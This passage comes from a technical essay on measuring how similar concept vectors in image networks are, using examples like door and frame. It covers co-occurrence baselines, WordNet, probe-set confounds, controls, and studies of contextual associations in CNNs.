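| Door | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| No door | 100 | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

The first score is the response of one object's vector to the other object's images, which is how *Explaining Explainability* defines entanglement. The door vector v is entangled with "frame" if

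a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

for every activation a⁺ from an image with a frame and every activation a⁻ from an image without one. Taken literally, a single exception among thousands of images would be enough to break the condition. A graded version is the share of all such pairs that satisfy it, with ties counting half. A share of 1 meets the definition, and 0.5 means no response.

However, the score for one object should be measured on images that don't contain the other. Suppose a perfect door detector outputs 1 for a door and 0 otherwise. In the invented photographs, 93% of the images with a frame also show a door, compared with 7% of those without a frame, so the detector would score 0.93 for "frame" without responding to frames at all. The score should instead compare the 100 images that have only a frame with the 7,900 that have neither object. On those images, the detector scores 0.5.

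The response can also differ from the cosine. In the example of doors and lamps, the classifier's door vector is (1, −1), and a lamp adds (1, 1) to the activations. Their dot product is 0, so the door vector does not respond to lamps, although its cosine with the classifier's lamp vector is −0.71. Unlike the cosine, the response can change when the two objects swap roles. A researcher who tests the blind vector on bare windows and the window vector on blinds over glass doors may get a strong response in only one of the tests.

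The second score is the overlap of activation masks. Applying a pixel-level vector and a cut-off to every region of an image gives a mask, M, of the regions where the vector finds its object. The overlap of two masks is the area that they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over all images:

overlap = Σ |M(door) ∩ M(frame)| / Σ |M(door) ∪ M(frame)|

Researchers more often compare a mask with the pixels that annotators labelled, and the same formula can compare the door vector's mask with the labelled frame pixels. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also use recall, which divides the shared area by the labelled area alone. If the door mask covers 5,000 pixels, the frame covers 1,000, and 800 belong to both, the overlap is 800/5,200, or 0.15, while recall is 0.80. The choice of measure can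 change which concept matches best. For one unit in a ResNet-18, it was "house" by overlap (0.098) and "bandstand" by recall (0.631). Recall suits thin objects such as frames, but a mask that covers the whole picture would get perfect recall.

Two vectors can point in the same direction and still give different masks, because each has its own cut-off. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples because a direction selects a set only in combination with a cut-off and an activation rule. If one feature is active on 2,000 images and another with the same direction but a higher cut-off is active on 200 of them, the cosine is 1 and the overlap of the two sets is 0.10.

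A simple measure of the third score, co-activation, is the number of images on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Suppose a door feature and a frame feature have perpendicular directions, and each is active exactly when its object is present. In the 10,000 photographs, both are active on 1,400 images and at least one on 2,100, so co-activation is 0.67 although the cosine is 0. This co-activation comes entirely from the objects appearing together in the photographs. Concept vectors fitted to the same photographs could still mix the two directions, because most of the images with a door also show a frame. Co-activation can also be low when the cosine is high. Cats and dogs have a pixel-level cosine of 0.81 in AlexNet, but a cat feature and a dog feature would seldom be active on the same image.

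How often two features co-activate also depends on whether one counts images or regions. Fel and colleagues describe "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2, which activate across most of a picture except on a particular object, such as a rabbit, and stop activating if that object is removed. An "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits and a feature for the rabbit itself would co-activate in nearly every picture of a rabbit, but in almost no region of those pictures.

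### What one vector per object hides

All of these scores except co-activation assume that a single vector can represent an object. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) question this assumption in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. A network may split "car" into nearby cars and distant cars, or its representations of "bus" and "truck" may partly overlap. A vector fitted to the whole probe set averages over these differences. Mikriukov and colleagues report that as few as 50 to 100 training images are enough for this averaging to hide the smaller subgroups.

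Suppose half of the doors in a probe set are panelled and half are glass. Panelled doors have the direction (1, 0), the same as door frames, and glass doors have the direction (0, 1). Each panelled door then has a cosine of 1 with "frame", and each glass door has a cosine of 0. The average door vector is (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine with "frame" is 0.71, so averaging makes all doors look moderately linked to their frames when no individual door is.

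An alternative is to fit one vector per image. The method takes a layer's activations for the image, enlarges each filter's output to the image's size, and looks for the weights that best combine these outputs to reproduce the object's mask. Clustering the vectors from all the images reveals subgroups, and vectors far from the rest indicate unusual images. A study of six networks found that these local vectors mark objects about as well as global ones. It also found that the sets of vectors for car, bus and truck overlapped in an early layer of DETR, a transformer-based object detector.

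A simple similarity score for door and frame, computed from these clouds, is the share of door vectors whose nearest neighbour is a frame vector. The neighbours should come from different pictures, because a vector fitted to a single image also reflects what distinguishes the object from that image's background. A door and a frame from the same photograph could therefore be neighbours because they share a background, such as the same wallpaper.

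A single vector cannot accurately describe some objects, however many images one uses. Zhang and colleagues prove that one direction and one cut-off can separate a concept exactly only if the region spanned by its examples, including every point between them, does not touch the region spanned by everything else. If a layer places white doors at one end of a line, black doors at the other and grey walls in the middle, no single direction can find all the doors without including the walls. Accuracy on held-out images will then be low, and the cosines will be a poor measure of how similar doors are to other objects.

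### Testing a score against co-occurrence

A high cosine between door and frame is consistent with the network having learned the link from co-occurrence. To test this, one has to count how often objects appear together and check whether the cosines correlate with the counts across many pairs. The table shows the results of several ways to turn counts into a score, for the invented doors and frames and for doors and walls. In this example, walls appear in 9,000 of the 10,000 photographs and in 1,900 of the 2,000 with a door.

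| Measure | Calculation for door and frame | Door and frame | Door and wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the other object, given a door | 1,400/2,000 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a door, given the other object | 1,400/1,500 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1,400/2,100 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Correlation | (1,400 × 7,900 − 600 × 100)/√(2,000 × 8,000 × 1,500 × 8,500) | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Pointwise mutual information | log₂(0.14/(0.20 × 0.15)) | 2.2 bits | 0.08 bits |

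Conditional probabilities show the direction of the dependence, but they are misleading for common objects. For example, 95% of photographs with a door also have a wall, but so do 90% of all photographs. Jaccard overlap, the number of images with both objects divided by the number with either, is easy to interpret but, unlike correlation and pointwise mutual information, doesn't correct for chance. If door and frame occurred independently, they would appear together in 300 images. The actual count is 4.7 times that, which gives a pointwise mutual information of 2.2 bits.

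Pointwise mutual information favours rare objects. Two objects that appear in 10 images each would score 9.0 bits from only 5 shared images. The measure also has no finite value for pairs that never appear together. Correlation avoids both problems and is the better default for a large table of objects, though it cannot get close to 1 if one object is much more common than the other.

Ideally, the counts come from the images used to train the network. ImageNet has no labels for door frames or sidewalks, so researchers who study ImageNet classifiers have to use counts from ADE20K or Broden and assume that the proportions are similar. The training method can weaken that assumption. The ResNet-50 in *Explaining Explainability* was trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so its training images included combinations of objects that never appeared together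 in the original photographs.

### Using WordNet as a second baseline

Even if the cosine similarities rise with the co-occurrence counts, shared category could be the cause, because objects of the same kind, such as cups and plates, often appear together. WordNet can help check this, because its "is-a" links record what category objects belong to, not which scenes they appear in. Massidda and Bacciu matched Broden's 672 object labels to WordNet entries and added the more general terms above them, which gave 1,177 concepts. They can build a mask for "animal", which nobody had labelled, by combining the masks for "dog", "cat" and the other animals.

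To score how close two entries are, they use the Jiang–Conrath measure. It starts from the information content of a term, IC = −log₂ P, where P is the probability that a word in a large body of text refers to that kind of thing. The distance between two terms is

distance(a, b) = IC(a) + IC(b) − 2 × IC(c)

where c is the most specific category that includes both. With invented values, suppose "dog" has 9 bits, "cat" 10 and their shared category "carnivore" 8. Their distance is 9 + 10 − 16 = 3 bits. If "door" has 9 bits, "door frame" 12, and the nearest category that includes both is "structure", with 5, their distance is 11 bits.

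Co-occurrence thus predicts a high cosine for door and frame and a lower one for dog and cat, and WordNet predicts the reverse. Pairs on which the two baselines disagree are the most informative. To use all the pairs at once, one can fit

cosine = b₀ + b₁ × (co-occurrence) + b₂ × (closeness in WordNet)

and see whether b₁ stays positive. The usual significance test would be too generous, because each object belongs to many pairs. A better one shuffles the names of the objects in the co-occurrence table a thousand times, refits the equation each time, and checks how often the shuffled b₁ is as large as the real one. Even a clear result would leave visual resemblance and shared context as possible causes, unless the researcher adds measures of those to the equation.

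*Explaining Explainability* lists bicycle, road and hedge as neighbours of "sidewalk" in a ResNet-50. Only road belongs to a similar category, so the WordNet baseline alone would not have predicted this list. Co-occurrence or shared context fits it better.

Fong and Vedaldi compared whole matrices in this way. They calculated the cosines between all pairs of 501 concepts in each of 11 networks, and the corresponding similarities in WordNet and word2vec, then summed the squared differences between matrices. The image-level vectors came closer to WordNet than the pixel-level ones did. This is surprising if pixel-level vectors group objects by category, as the neighbours of "dog" suggest. The measure may be partly responsible, because squared differences depend on how high the cosines are overall as well as their order. In the published lists of neighbours for "dog" and "house", the pixel-level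 cosines are mostly higher than the image-level ones. If WordNet gives most pairs a low similarity, this alone would increase the distance. A rank correlation would avoid the problem.

### How closely concept vectors follow co-occurrence

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, directly tested whether concept vectors capture known relations. For their reference, they gave each concept a row of ones and zeros showing which training images have it, and treated concepts with similar rows as related. In the invented example, the cosine between the rows for doors and frames is 1,400/√(2,000 × 1,500), or 0.81. This cosine is not corrected for chance. For doors and walls it is 0.45, but it would be 0.42 even if the two were unrelated.

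To compare two sets of vectors, the researchers listed each concept's nearest neighbours in both sets, usually three, and calculated the share that the two lists had in common. If the neighbours of "door" are "frame", "wall" and "handle" in one set and "frame", "floor" and "handle" in the other, the agreement for "door" is two thirds. The general level of the cosines doesn't affect this comparison. The researchers used the measure to test whether the neighbours stayed the same after retraining with a different random seed (stability) or after slight changes to the images and labels (robustness). They also used it to test whether the neighbours matched the concepts' effects on the predicted class (faithfulness).

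The easiest test used handwritten digits in which every digit has its own colour. Concept vectors always paired each digit with its colour. The embeddings inside a concept embedding model, a network that learns to predict named concepts along with the class, did so for 87% of concepts on average. The concept vectors' perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the images of a given digit are the same as the images with its colour, so the two vectors would match in almost any network.

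Another test used 112 of the 312 attributes, such as wing colour, labelled in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Both the concept vectors and the embeddings fell well short of the reference in stability, robustness and faithfulness. The researchers also tested an algorithm that takes the attributes an expert has supplied for a bird and fills in each missing one from the most similar known attributes. Similarities from the reference rows improved species prediction when the expert supplied between 20% and 80% of the attributes, but similarities from the concept vectors or the embeddings reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

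The mismatch with co-occurrence, which Raman and colleagues regard as a failure of the methods, is ambiguous evidence of what a network has learned. The network may represent grey wings and grey tails in separate directions even though they usually appear together, in which case a low cosine would be correct. Or the vectors may be too noisy to show a link that exists. The low stability on CUB suggests that noise is at least part of the explanation, which is a good reason to check self-similarity before interpreting any pair.

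Fel and colleagues compared how similar the 32,000 feature directions in DINOv2, a newer model, were to one another with how often the features were active together. The correlation was 0.28, so co-activation accounted for about 8% of the variation in similarity (0.28² ≈ 0.08). They conclude that co-activation has some influence on the geometry of the directions but is not the main principle behind it.

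Three aspects of the method may have lowered the correlation. First, it counted co-activation only within single regions of a picture, so a door in one region and its frame in the next would not count. Second, it summed the products of the activations without correcting for how often each feature is active, and three of the features, which record position, are active across the entire dataset. Third, it allows only about eight active features per region, so when two features have similar directions, one may keep the other from being included. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference, and it would reduce co-activation for the pairs with the highest cosines. A count of labelled objects over whole images would avoid all three problems and test more directly whether DINOv2 links objects that share a scene.

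## How the test images can produce a similarity by themselves

Cosines can rise with the co-occurrence counts even if the network does not link the objects. Objects also appear together in the probe photographs, which can give them similar concept vectors even when the network stores the objects in perpendicular directions. "Red" and "triangle" were an extreme case, because the rules of the Elements dataset excluded some combinations. Ordinary photographs of doors and frames can be nearly as misleading.

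### A network that keeps door and frame apart

Suppose that a layer's activation for an image is

a = x d + y f + noise

where x is 1 if the image shows a door and 0 if it doesn't, y is 1 or 0 in the same way for a frame, and d and f are perpendicular directions of length 1. The noise averages zero, has the same variance in every direction and does not depend on the objects. This imaginary network has no link between the two objects, since a bare frame never moves the activation along d.

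In the difference-of-means vector for "door", which comes from subtracting averages, the noise cancels out, but the frames do not, because they are more common in the images with doors:

door vector = d + p f, where p = P(frame | door) − P(frame | no door)

frame vector = q d + f, where q = P(door | frame) − P(door | no frame)

cosine = (p + q) / √((1 + p²)(1 + q²))

In the 10,000 invented photographs used earlier to compare scores, a frame appears in 1,400 of the 2,000 images with a door and in 100 of the 8,000 without one, so p is about 0.69. The same calculation gives a q of 0.86, and the cosine is 0.97. For doors and walls, which appear together only slightly more often than chance, the formula gives a cosine of 0.17.

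Thin frames make the problem worse. If a frame changes the activation only 0.3 times as much as a door, the frame vector is 0.86 d + 0.3 f. This is mostly the door direction, so the cosine rises to 0.99.

Two of the checks described earlier fail in this network. The first was whether cosines rise with co-occurrence across many pairs. For two equally common objects whose presence is correlated at r, the formula reduces to 2r/(1 + r²), which is 0.55 for a modest correlation of 0.3. A regression would therefore find a clear relation between co-occurrence and cosine even if the network linked nothing. The second was whether the door vector responds to images that have a frame but no door. It does, because it contains some of the frame direction. With a noise variance of 0.1, a frame-only image would score higher on the door vector than an image with neither object about 90% of the time.

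Adding photographs of the same kind only makes the estimates of p and q more precise. When *Probing the Probes* enlarged its probe sets from 10 to 250 images, its difference-of-means vectors did not become more accurate, and the average cosine between the vectors for different objects rose. The study attributes the lack of improvement to averaging, which limits the influence of any single counterexample. If a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one image without it barely changes the mean.

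### Classifier weights and activation patterns

A linear classifier can partly correct for the frames. The linear discriminant, one of the simplest, starts from the same difference of averages and adjusts it for the spread within the two groups:

w = C⁻¹ (average with a door − average without a door)

Here C is the pooled covariance matrix, which is the average of the covariance matrices of the activations within each group, weighted by group size. The discriminant gives less weight to directions along which images in the same group vary a lot. Frames add such variation, because 30% of the images with a door lack a frame and about 1% of the images without a door have one. The pooled variance of frame presence is 0.052, so with a noise variance of s², the discriminant multiplies p by s²/(s² + 0.052). For the frame vector, it multiplies q by s²/(s² + 0.065).

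| Method | Frame component of the door vector | Door component of the frame vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant, noise variance 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Discriminant, noise variance 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Discriminant, noise variance 1 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The door direction is enough to identify a door when the noise is low, but when the noise is high, the frame provides useful extra evidence, so the classifier uses it too. These figures use all 10,000 images. If the set had equal numbers of images with and without each object, as most probe sets do, the cosine would be 0.17 at a noise variance of 0.01 and 0.72 at a variance of 0.1.

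The distinction between a classifier's weights and the pattern that a concept leaves in the activations comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), discussed which methods allow conclusions about brain processes. As *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains, a decoder may give weight to a source with no relevant signal just to cancel noise that it shares with another source. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* sets out the conversion that Haufe and colleagues proposed. For a single classifier, it is

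pattern = (covariance of the activations × weights) / variance of the classifier's output

For doors and frames, this conversion makes the score worse. At any noise level, it turns the discriminant's weights back into the difference of means, so the cosine returns to 0.97.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend using patterns as concept vectors in *Navigating Neural Space*, and prove that the pattern is the difference of means when a concept is either present or absent. In one of their examples, the concept changes only the first of two units, but both units share noise. If the shared noise runs diagonally with a variance of 1, and each unit also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1, their formula gives a weight vector of (1, −0.83). The difference of means recovers the true direction, (1, 0), which is about 40 degrees away from that vector.

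They also tested the two methods on image classifiers, using pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of a skin lesion. They took the change in activation within each pair as the true direction. The difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at telling which images had the concept.

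However, their argument that noise leaves the pattern unchanged assumes the noise is independent of the concept label. They count the signals of other concepts as noise, and the signal for "frame" is not independent of the label "door". They leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

The classifier's lower cosine isn't always more accurate either. Suppose a second network does link the objects, so that the cosine between d and f is 0.5. The table compares the scores for the two networks. "Balanced" means that the four combinations of door and frame are equally common.

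| Photographs and method | No link (true cosine 0) | Link (true cosine 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, difference of means | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, discriminant, noise variance 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary, discriminant, noise variance 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Balanced, discriminant, noise variance 0.1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Balanced, difference of means | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the difference of means on balanced photographs gives the right answer for both networks. On ordinary photographs, the difference of means gives them nearly the same score. The discriminant can give the linked network the lower score, because it subtracts the part of the door direction that overlaps with the frame direction.

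### Scores from real photographs

Measured scores also depend on the fitting method. In *Probing the Probes*, the average cosine between different objects' vectors in a ResNet-50 was 0.206 for the difference of means and 0.086 for classifier weights. When each filter had a single weight for all positions, the averages were 0.362 and 0.073. The gap between the methods fits the derivation, although many of these pairs may also have real links. With only 10 images, the two methods gave almost the same vectors, so a classifier is unlikely to provide its partial correction when the probe set is very small.

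The highest classifier cosines in the study were between things found in similar places: 0.535 for countertop and toilet, 0.502 for towel and toilet, and 0.448 for bush and river. The lowest was −0.374, for sky and toilet. Bathroom photographs seldom show the sky, so p and q would be negative for that pair. If the sky appeared in 40% of photographs and toilets in 5%, but never together, the difference of means would give a cosine of −0.46 even in a network that kept the directions for sky and toilet perpendicular.

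The study also trained vectors without pictures of the object. For "horse", it fitted an ordinary classifier and collected 50 images without horses that the classifier had mistaken for horse images. It then trained a second classifier to separate those mistakes from other images without horses. Across 148 objects, these second classifiers detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62.

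The study concludes that probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, such as roads for "car". The accuracy is better evidence for this than the cosine, because the first vector was used to select the images for the second, so the two would be similar even if the first were arbitrary. Some of the mistakes may also have been images of things that look like the concept. The study notes that the mistakes for "dog" suggest a response to features of living animals, which is weak evidence of a link between dogs and the places where they appear.

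### Door and frame in the same cell

Fitting vectors to an object's pixels avoids some of these problems, but neighbouring objects can share cells of the network's grid. Suppose that, in a 7 × 7 grid of 32-pixel cells, a doorway fills exactly three columns and six rows, and its frame is 10 pixels wide on the left, right and top. Then 13 of the 18 cells contain both frame and door. In a typical cell at the side, 31% of the area is frame and 69% is door.

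Before fitting, the researcher must shrink each object's mask to the size of the grid. If a single frame pixel labels a cell "frame", 13 cells have both labels. If the object must fill more than half of the cell, only the two upper corners count as frame, and no cell has both labels. Suppose each cell's activation mixes perpendicular door and frame directions in proportion to the area each object covers. Subtracting averages within this one image then gives a cosine of 0.96 under the first rule and 0.61 under the second, although the network has no link between the objects.

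Averaging over more pictures would not remove the effect, because frames always border their doors. A finer grid would reduce it but not eliminate it, because each cell responds to an area of the picture larger than its own square. Some methods enlarge that area further. Schwalbe describes a variant of Net2Vec that uses windows of several cells to give the concept model more context. The larger windows may help locate an object, but they also bring more of the neighbouring object into the measurement.

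A window and a lowered blind can occupy exactly the same pixels. Suppose 30% of the windows in a probe set have a lowered blind that hides all the glass, and annotators label the area as both "window" and "blind". If glass and slats are represented by perpendicular unit vectors g and b, and the negative images contain neither, the window vector is 0.7 g + 0.3 b and the blind vector is b. Their cosine is 0.39 even though no cell contains both glass and slats, so a finer grid cannot change this score.

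Position in the picture can also produce similarity. In *Probing the Probes*, vectors for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. Vectors for two outdoor objects could share that component. Among vectors fitted to masks, the average cosine between different objects was 0.336 with separate weights for each position and 0.055 with one weight per filter, which suggests that much of the similarity came from position.

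### Controls

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) emphasises that probes measure correlations. Methods for identifying causes need more specialised data. The most useful data for testing a link between door and frame are images that show one object without the other.

A balanced probe set has equal numbers of images with both objects, only a door, only a frame, and neither. This makes p and q zero, so co-occurrence in the probe images no longer adds to the cosine. In the invented collection, the 100 frame-only images would limit the set to 400 in total. To use all 10,000, the researcher can average each group separately and calculate

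door vector = ½ [(both − frame only) + (door only − neither)]

with the corresponding formula for the frame. Comparing the two differences in the brackets also tests the assumption that activations add up. If they point in clearly different directions, the effect of a door depends on whether a frame is present, and a single door vector is a poor summary.

A test set balanced for two objects can still be unbalanced in the scenes around them. Suppose the images with a door, a frame or both are all indoors and those with neither are all outdoors. If "indoors" has its own direction, as strong as that of a door, the cosine between door and frame is 0.20 even in a network that does not link them. The images with neither object should therefore come from the same kinds of room as the rest. Labelling errors have a smaller effect. If a fifth of the frame-only images had an unlabelled door, these errors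 by themselves would produce a cosine of 0.10. A harder problem is that doors without frames tend to be unusual ones, such as cupboard doors, so a score from the balanced set may apply to a different kind of door.

Masking or inpainting one object avoids that problem because the rest of the picture stays the same, so it cannot explain the change in activation. To get a vector for the door, the researcher covers it, or has an image model replace it with wall, and subtracts the edited picture's activation from the original's. Doing the same with the frame gives the second vector.

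However, the edit itself changes the activation. If a grey patch has as strong an effect as the object it replaces, and the patch's effect is the same for door and frame, their difference vectors will have a cosine of 0.5 even if the classifier doesn't link the two. Covering a piece of bare wall with a patch of the same shape gives an estimate of this effect. Inpainting avoids the grey patch, but the image model may leave traces or draw another door inside the remaining frame. For a blind, the researcher also has to choose what appears behind it, since the photograph doesn't show that.

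*Probing the Probes* made the opposite edit, keeping the object and replacing its background with a random image. The accuracy of classifier vectors fell from 83% to 55%, and that of difference-of-means vectors from 80% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of vectors fitted to masks fell only from 63% to 59%. This suggests that the first two kinds depend heavily on the background, although some of the drop may come from pasted objects looking unnatural. Other experiments remove the surroundings altogether by placing objects on blank backgrounds.

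An untrained network of the same design, with random weights, shows how much similarity the pictures, labels and grid can produce without learning. The researcher should use the same images and fitting method, and repeat the measurement with several sets of random weights. If door and frame score as high in the untrained network as in the trained one, the score isn't evidence of a learned link. Random filters respond mainly to simple differences in colour and pattern, so the same photographs can affect the two networks differently, and the untrained score can't simply be subtracted from the trained one. *Probing the Probes* did not include this control, so its score of 0.535 for countertop and toilet could come from the network, the photographs or both.

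If a trained network scores higher than an untrained one, it may have learned shapes or textures that the two objects share. To test this, a researcher can compare the pair with others that look about as similar but seldom appear together. For example, a tall bookcase has a similar outline to a door but usually stands away from one. For blinds and windows, a ventilation grille would be a better substitute for the blind than a radiator, which has similar ridges but often hangs under a window. Brust and Denzler found little agreement among the visual measures they compared, so no comparison pair will match every kind of resemblance. It is best to use several pairs and more than one measure.

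Testing several layers shows whether a result depends on one arbitrary choice. A cosine can rise with depth even without training, because receptive fields grow and those covering the door and frame overlap more in later layers. The trained and untrained networks should therefore be compared layer by layer. Probe accuracy alone is also not enough for choosing a layer. *Probing the Probes* found several late layers in which moving activations along the "dog" vector did not clearly favour dog breeds over other classes. The study attributes this to poor vectors, because a linear classifier can usually separate a concept at least as well in later layers as in earlier ones.

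None of these controls can identify which feature of the training data caused a link. Neither can methods that separate vectors after fitting, since they leave the training unchanged. Identifying the cause requires training on different versions of the data, as in the cleaner version of the Elements experiment.

### Interpreting the results together

The table assumes difference-of-means vectors, unless it names another method, and enough images for each object's self-similarity to be high.

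| Pattern of results | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| High on ordinary photographs, near zero on balanced ones | The probe images produced the score |
| High on ordinary photographs with difference of means, low with a classifier | Undecided: a linked and an unlinked network can both give this result |
| High with pixel masks, but much lower with a stricter rule for shrinking them | Shared cells account for much of the score |
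| High on balanced photographs, and as high in an untrained network | Visual resemblance, shared cells or unbalanced scenes could explain the score without learning |
| High on balanced photographs, low in an untrained network, and as high for lookalike pairs that seldom appear together | The network has learned visual features that the objects share |
| High on balanced photographs and after removing each object in turn, but low in an untrained network and for lookalike pairs | The network has learned a link; co-occurrence, shared context and shared category all remain possible causes |
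| High in only one layer of the trained network | The link may be limited to that layer, or the result may be chance; repeat with new images |
| Low on balanced photographs and after removing each object in turn | The network keeps the two directions apart, though it may still use both as evidence for the same class |

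## What tests with isolated objects show

Balanced probe sets take work to assemble, and for some pairs of objects almost no suitable photographs exist. Showing each object alone on a blank background also avoids the problem. If a bicycle and a helmet shown this way produce similar activations, the similarity cannot come from helmets in the bicycle pictures.

Researchers who run such tests usually skip concept vectors and compare the activations directly. The raw similarities then need a baseline, because every picture has the same white background, which can raise all the cosine similarities, just as the grey patches used for masking can. The result therefore depends on whether the bicycle is more similar to the helmet than to the fork.

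Testing objects in isolation suits things that people can pick up or move apart. People rarely see a door frame without a door, and a window blind cut out of its photograph is a striped rectangle. The published tests use objects that are easier to separate, so they provide only indirect evidence about the door and window pairs.

### Bicycle and helmet on a white background

In *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022) chose 73 pairs of objects from the same context, such as bicycle and helmet, easel and palette, or hairdryer and barber's chair. They collected five photographs of each object on a white background, 730 in all, and checked the pairs with 72 people in three experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the related pairs 5.02 on average and mismatched pairs 1.88. Participants said they would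 expect the two objects in the same picture for 86% of related pairs and 9% of mismatched ones.

The main network was a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. At each of 13 layers, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the activations for two pictures, which is the cosine after subtracting each list's own average. They then scored each context with a ratio:

ratio = (average correlation between the two paired objects) / (average correlation between either object and unrelated objects)

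A ratio of 1 means the paired objects are no more alike than unrelated ones. For comparison, the same type of ratio was calculated for different pictures of the same kind of object, such as two hairdryers.

| Layer of VGG16 | Same object category | Same context |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 and later | above 1.1 | above 1.01 |
| Layer 25 | 2.23 | 1.62 |
| Layer 27 (last hidden layer analysed) | 3.05 | 2.01 |

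In the last two layers, sharing a context raised the ratio above 1 by about half as much as sharing a category did. From layer 4 on, a few unusual pairs could not have produced the context effect, because the reported t-values imply that the average ratio was at least one standard deviation above 1.

The growth of the ratio with depth is harder to interpret, because a ratio depends heavily on its denominator. These values are invented:

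| Case | Paired objects | Unrelated objects | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Late layer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Late layer, baseline near zero | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 51 |

The last two rows have the same difference, but one ratio is 25 times the other. Baselines near zero may explain why two of the 73 contexts had ratios several orders of magnitude above the rest. Aminoff and colleagues removed those two and analysed the remaining 71.

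The same caution applies to their comparison of networks. They tested AlexNet, VGG19, GoogLeNet, two ResNets and a recurrent network, as well as networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled with 365 kinds of scene. Every network had ratios significantly above 1. The ratios were higher for older, shallower designs than for deeper ones, and higher for networks trained on ImageNet than for those trained on Places365. The researchers suggest that learning to distinguish objects captures the links between them better than learning to distinguish scenes. But a network that was never trained to distinguish objects may respond similarly to all isolated objects, which would raise the denominator and lower the ratio even if the link were just as strong.

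### How closely the ratios follow human judgement

Across all pairs, related and mismatched, the VGG16 ratios had a correlation of about 0.80 with people's judgements in all three experiments. Aminoff and colleagues point out that most of this correlation comes from the difference between the two groups, so they repeated the analysis on the 71 related pairs alone. There, the correlations with relatedness were only 0.21, 0.23 and 0.20. Only the 0.23 was significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing several layers. The correlations with reaction times were slightly stronger. In two of the experiments, people responded faster to pairs with higher ratios, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.27, which remained significant after the correction in the later layers.

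A lack of variety may have lowered the values more than noisy ratings did, since people judged nearly all the related pairs to be strongly related. Noise is not the main reason for the low values. When the researchers split the participants of the first experiment into two halves, the halves' ratings had a correlation of 0.69. By the standard formula, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.90 with the full group's ratings.

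In these results, VGG16 separates related from unrelated objects well but ranks the related pairs only roughly as people do. Given the choice of pairs, the ratios plausibly result from objects appearing together in the training photographs, but the study did not test this or count how often the paired objects appear together in ImageNet.

### Appearance, material and category

To check whether paired objects simply look alike, Aminoff and colleagues compared the pictures pixel by pixel and by their histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture. By both measures, related pairs were no more alike than unrelated pairs, with any difference less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Different pictures of the same object were clearly more alike, so the measures could detect at least some resemblance.

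However, these two measures would miss a lot of visual similarity. An easel and a palette may both be made of pale wood, but their pixels match only where the wood is in the same place in both pictures. Histograms of gradients largely ignore colour. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so it can respond to the wood wherever it is.

The results from the early layers suggest that the pixel and edge measures missed some visual similarity. The context ratio was already significantly above 1 at layer 4, where units mostly respond to edges, colours and simple textures in small areas. A learned association between bicycles and helmets is unlikely to appear so early, but similarity in materials or colours would. The ratio at layer 4 was too small to explain the value of 2.01 at layer 27. The study did not include an untrained VGG16, which would have helped to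 show how much of the effect depends on training.

A larger gap is that some of the paired objects also share a category. The pairs include oven and fridge, which are both kitchen appliances, and the researchers give table and chair, both furniture, as an example of a contextual association. A network could represent the objects in either pair similarly without having learned anything about kitchens or dining rooms. The study did exclude some confusing comparisons, such as treating other kitchen objects as "unrelated" to an oven. This keeps contextual links out of the ratio's denominator but leaves category links in the numerator. The WordNet distances described earlier would show how much of the ratio remains for pairs from different categories, such as bicycle and helmet.

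### From objects to whole scenes

Comparing an object with a scene avoids much of the category problem, since a steering wheel and a street are not the same kind of thing. Ohlan, Leeds and Aminoff (2024) made this comparison for 50 contexts in *Contextual Information Representation of Objects-Scenes in Deep CNNs*. Each context had four photographs of a scene and four of each of two objects that usually occur there. The objects were on white backgrounds, and the scene photographs contained neither object, so a living room paired with a television would be shown without one.

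They used the same kind of ratio at a low, a middle and a top layer of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with each network trained on either ImageNet or Places365. In the top layer of ResNet-50, both sets of objects were much closer to their own scenes after training on Places365 than after training on ImageNet. ResNet-18 showed the same difference clearly for only one of the two sets. In AlexNet's top layer, the choice of training dataset made no significant difference.

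This pattern fits the earlier account of training, since a television and the rest of a living room are evidence for the same scene label. By the same reasoning, scene training should also link two objects from one room. But Aminoff and colleagues found lower object-to-object ratios for networks trained on scenes (Places365) than for those trained on objects (ImageNet). Either the account is incomplete or ratios from differently trained networks are not comparable.

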